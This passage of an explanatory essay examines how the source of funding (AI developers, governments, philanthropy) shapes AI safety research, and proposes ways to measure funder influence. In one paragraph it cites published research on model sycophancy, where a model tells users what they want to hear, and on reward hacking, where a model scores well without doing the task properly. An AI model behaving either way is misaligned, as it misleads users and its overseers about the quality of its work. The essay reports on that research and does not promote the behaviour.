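A division of labour could also be efficient. A developer's staff can examine an unfinished model, and a university with a hospital can test whether doctors use it safely. The phone studies also measured different outcomes depending on the funder. Five of the 12 industry-funded experiments measured hormones and none tested memory or other mental skills, while more than half of the experiments with mixed funding did. Some of the gap in results could come from these differences in what was measured.

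But specialisation is efficient only if somebody studies the remaining topics. Strauss and colleagues found no company or university papers on addiction to AI systems or the risks of forming relationships with them. Their searches covered only 11 institutions and ended in March 2025, so psychologists elsewhere may well have filled the gap. Where they haven't, a likely reason is that the evidence is in companies' records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share those records with approved researchers. If lack of access is the main obstacle, moving a fund's money to a new board would do little to remove it.

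### Findings that developers did not want

Research funded by a company can still produce results the company would not welcome. A third of the phone experiments funded only by industry reported an effect. In AI, Anthropic has reported faults in the products it sells. In April 2025 it published an account of people using its Claude models to commit recruitment fraud, develop malicious software and run networks of fake accounts for political influence. Its researchers have also published work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

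Such cases disprove the strongest version of the complaint, that developers fund only favorable research. They are weaker evidence about how often unfavorable findings get published, since outsiders can't count the unpublished ones. The subject of a finding may also affect whether it is published. Blame for fraud falls mainly on the criminals, and a developer can hope to fix sycophancy in its next model. A finding that no available fix works, or that a profitable product should not be on sale, would be harder to publish.

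A developer's own staff see new failures first. A separate fund whose grantees can study only public models might therefore produce fewer embarrassing findings than the developer's internal team, even if those grantees can publish whatever they find.

### Governments and foundations narrow research too

A fund without companies still has other funders, who have preferences of their own. In *How governments influence public health research*, Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025) searched for reports of governments influencing studies they had paid for. They found 17 documents, mostly from Britain and Australia, describing 126 forms of influence. Officials had delayed publication or blocked it (the latter in four documents), controlled access to data, changed project staff and influenced how researchers framed their findings.

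Most of the cases involved applied research, such as evaluations of a policy or programme, and many concerned alcohol, tobacco or processed food. A minister who has just launched a policy has an interest in hearing that it works.

Senior and colleagues included only documents that reported influence, so their review shows what governments can do but not how often they do it. It also doesn't show whether a government is a better or worse funder than a company. The risk of influence also depends on the type of grant. A department that commissions an evaluation of its own programme has more to lose and more control than a research council that lets scientists propose their own topics.

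Philanthropy has been measured even less. Strauss and colleagues argue that ideas about human extinction, which spread from philosophers to company laboratories and university centres, drew attention away from present harms. They do not test this, and their figures could equally reflect the skills of the people those institutions hired. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues more generally that researchers are less likely to start projects that do not suit the dominant funder.

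That point applies strongly to AI safety. Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million, or nearly three-quarters, of the roughly $550 million that the funder bulletin counted from ten philanthropic sources in 2025. If its staff undervalue a line of research, scientists who work on it have few other sources of funding, whether or not a developer is involved. A separate fund would widen the field's agenda most if its judgement, as well as its legal owner, differed from those of existing funders.

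### What nobody has measured

No study has tracked an AI safety fund as it moved from a developer-linked host to a separate one, or the reverse, and compared it with a similar fund. The AI Safety Fund's move is the closest case, but the fund made only 23 grants in its two rounds.

Suppose a fund gives 30% of its grants to research that developers might find awkward, and a move to a trade association cuts this to 15%. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 120 grants from before the move and 120 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI Safety Fund would need roughly 20 funding rounds to make that many grants.

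A fund could get an answer sooner through an experiment, by sending the same 100 proposals, without the applicants' names, to two panels chosen by developers and two chosen by a separate board. Reviewers often disagree, so the fund would need to check whether the developers' panels differ from the board's panels more than two panels of the same kind differ from each other. The experiment would cost little compared with the grants.

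This would measure the choice of grantees but miss the proposals that researchers never wrote. To estimate that effect, a fund could invite several hundred researchers to submit a one-page idea, telling a random half that a developers' association would choose the winners and the other half that an independent board would. If the first group proposed fewer studies of developers' own conduct, the difference would show how much research a funder can discourage before it reads any applications.
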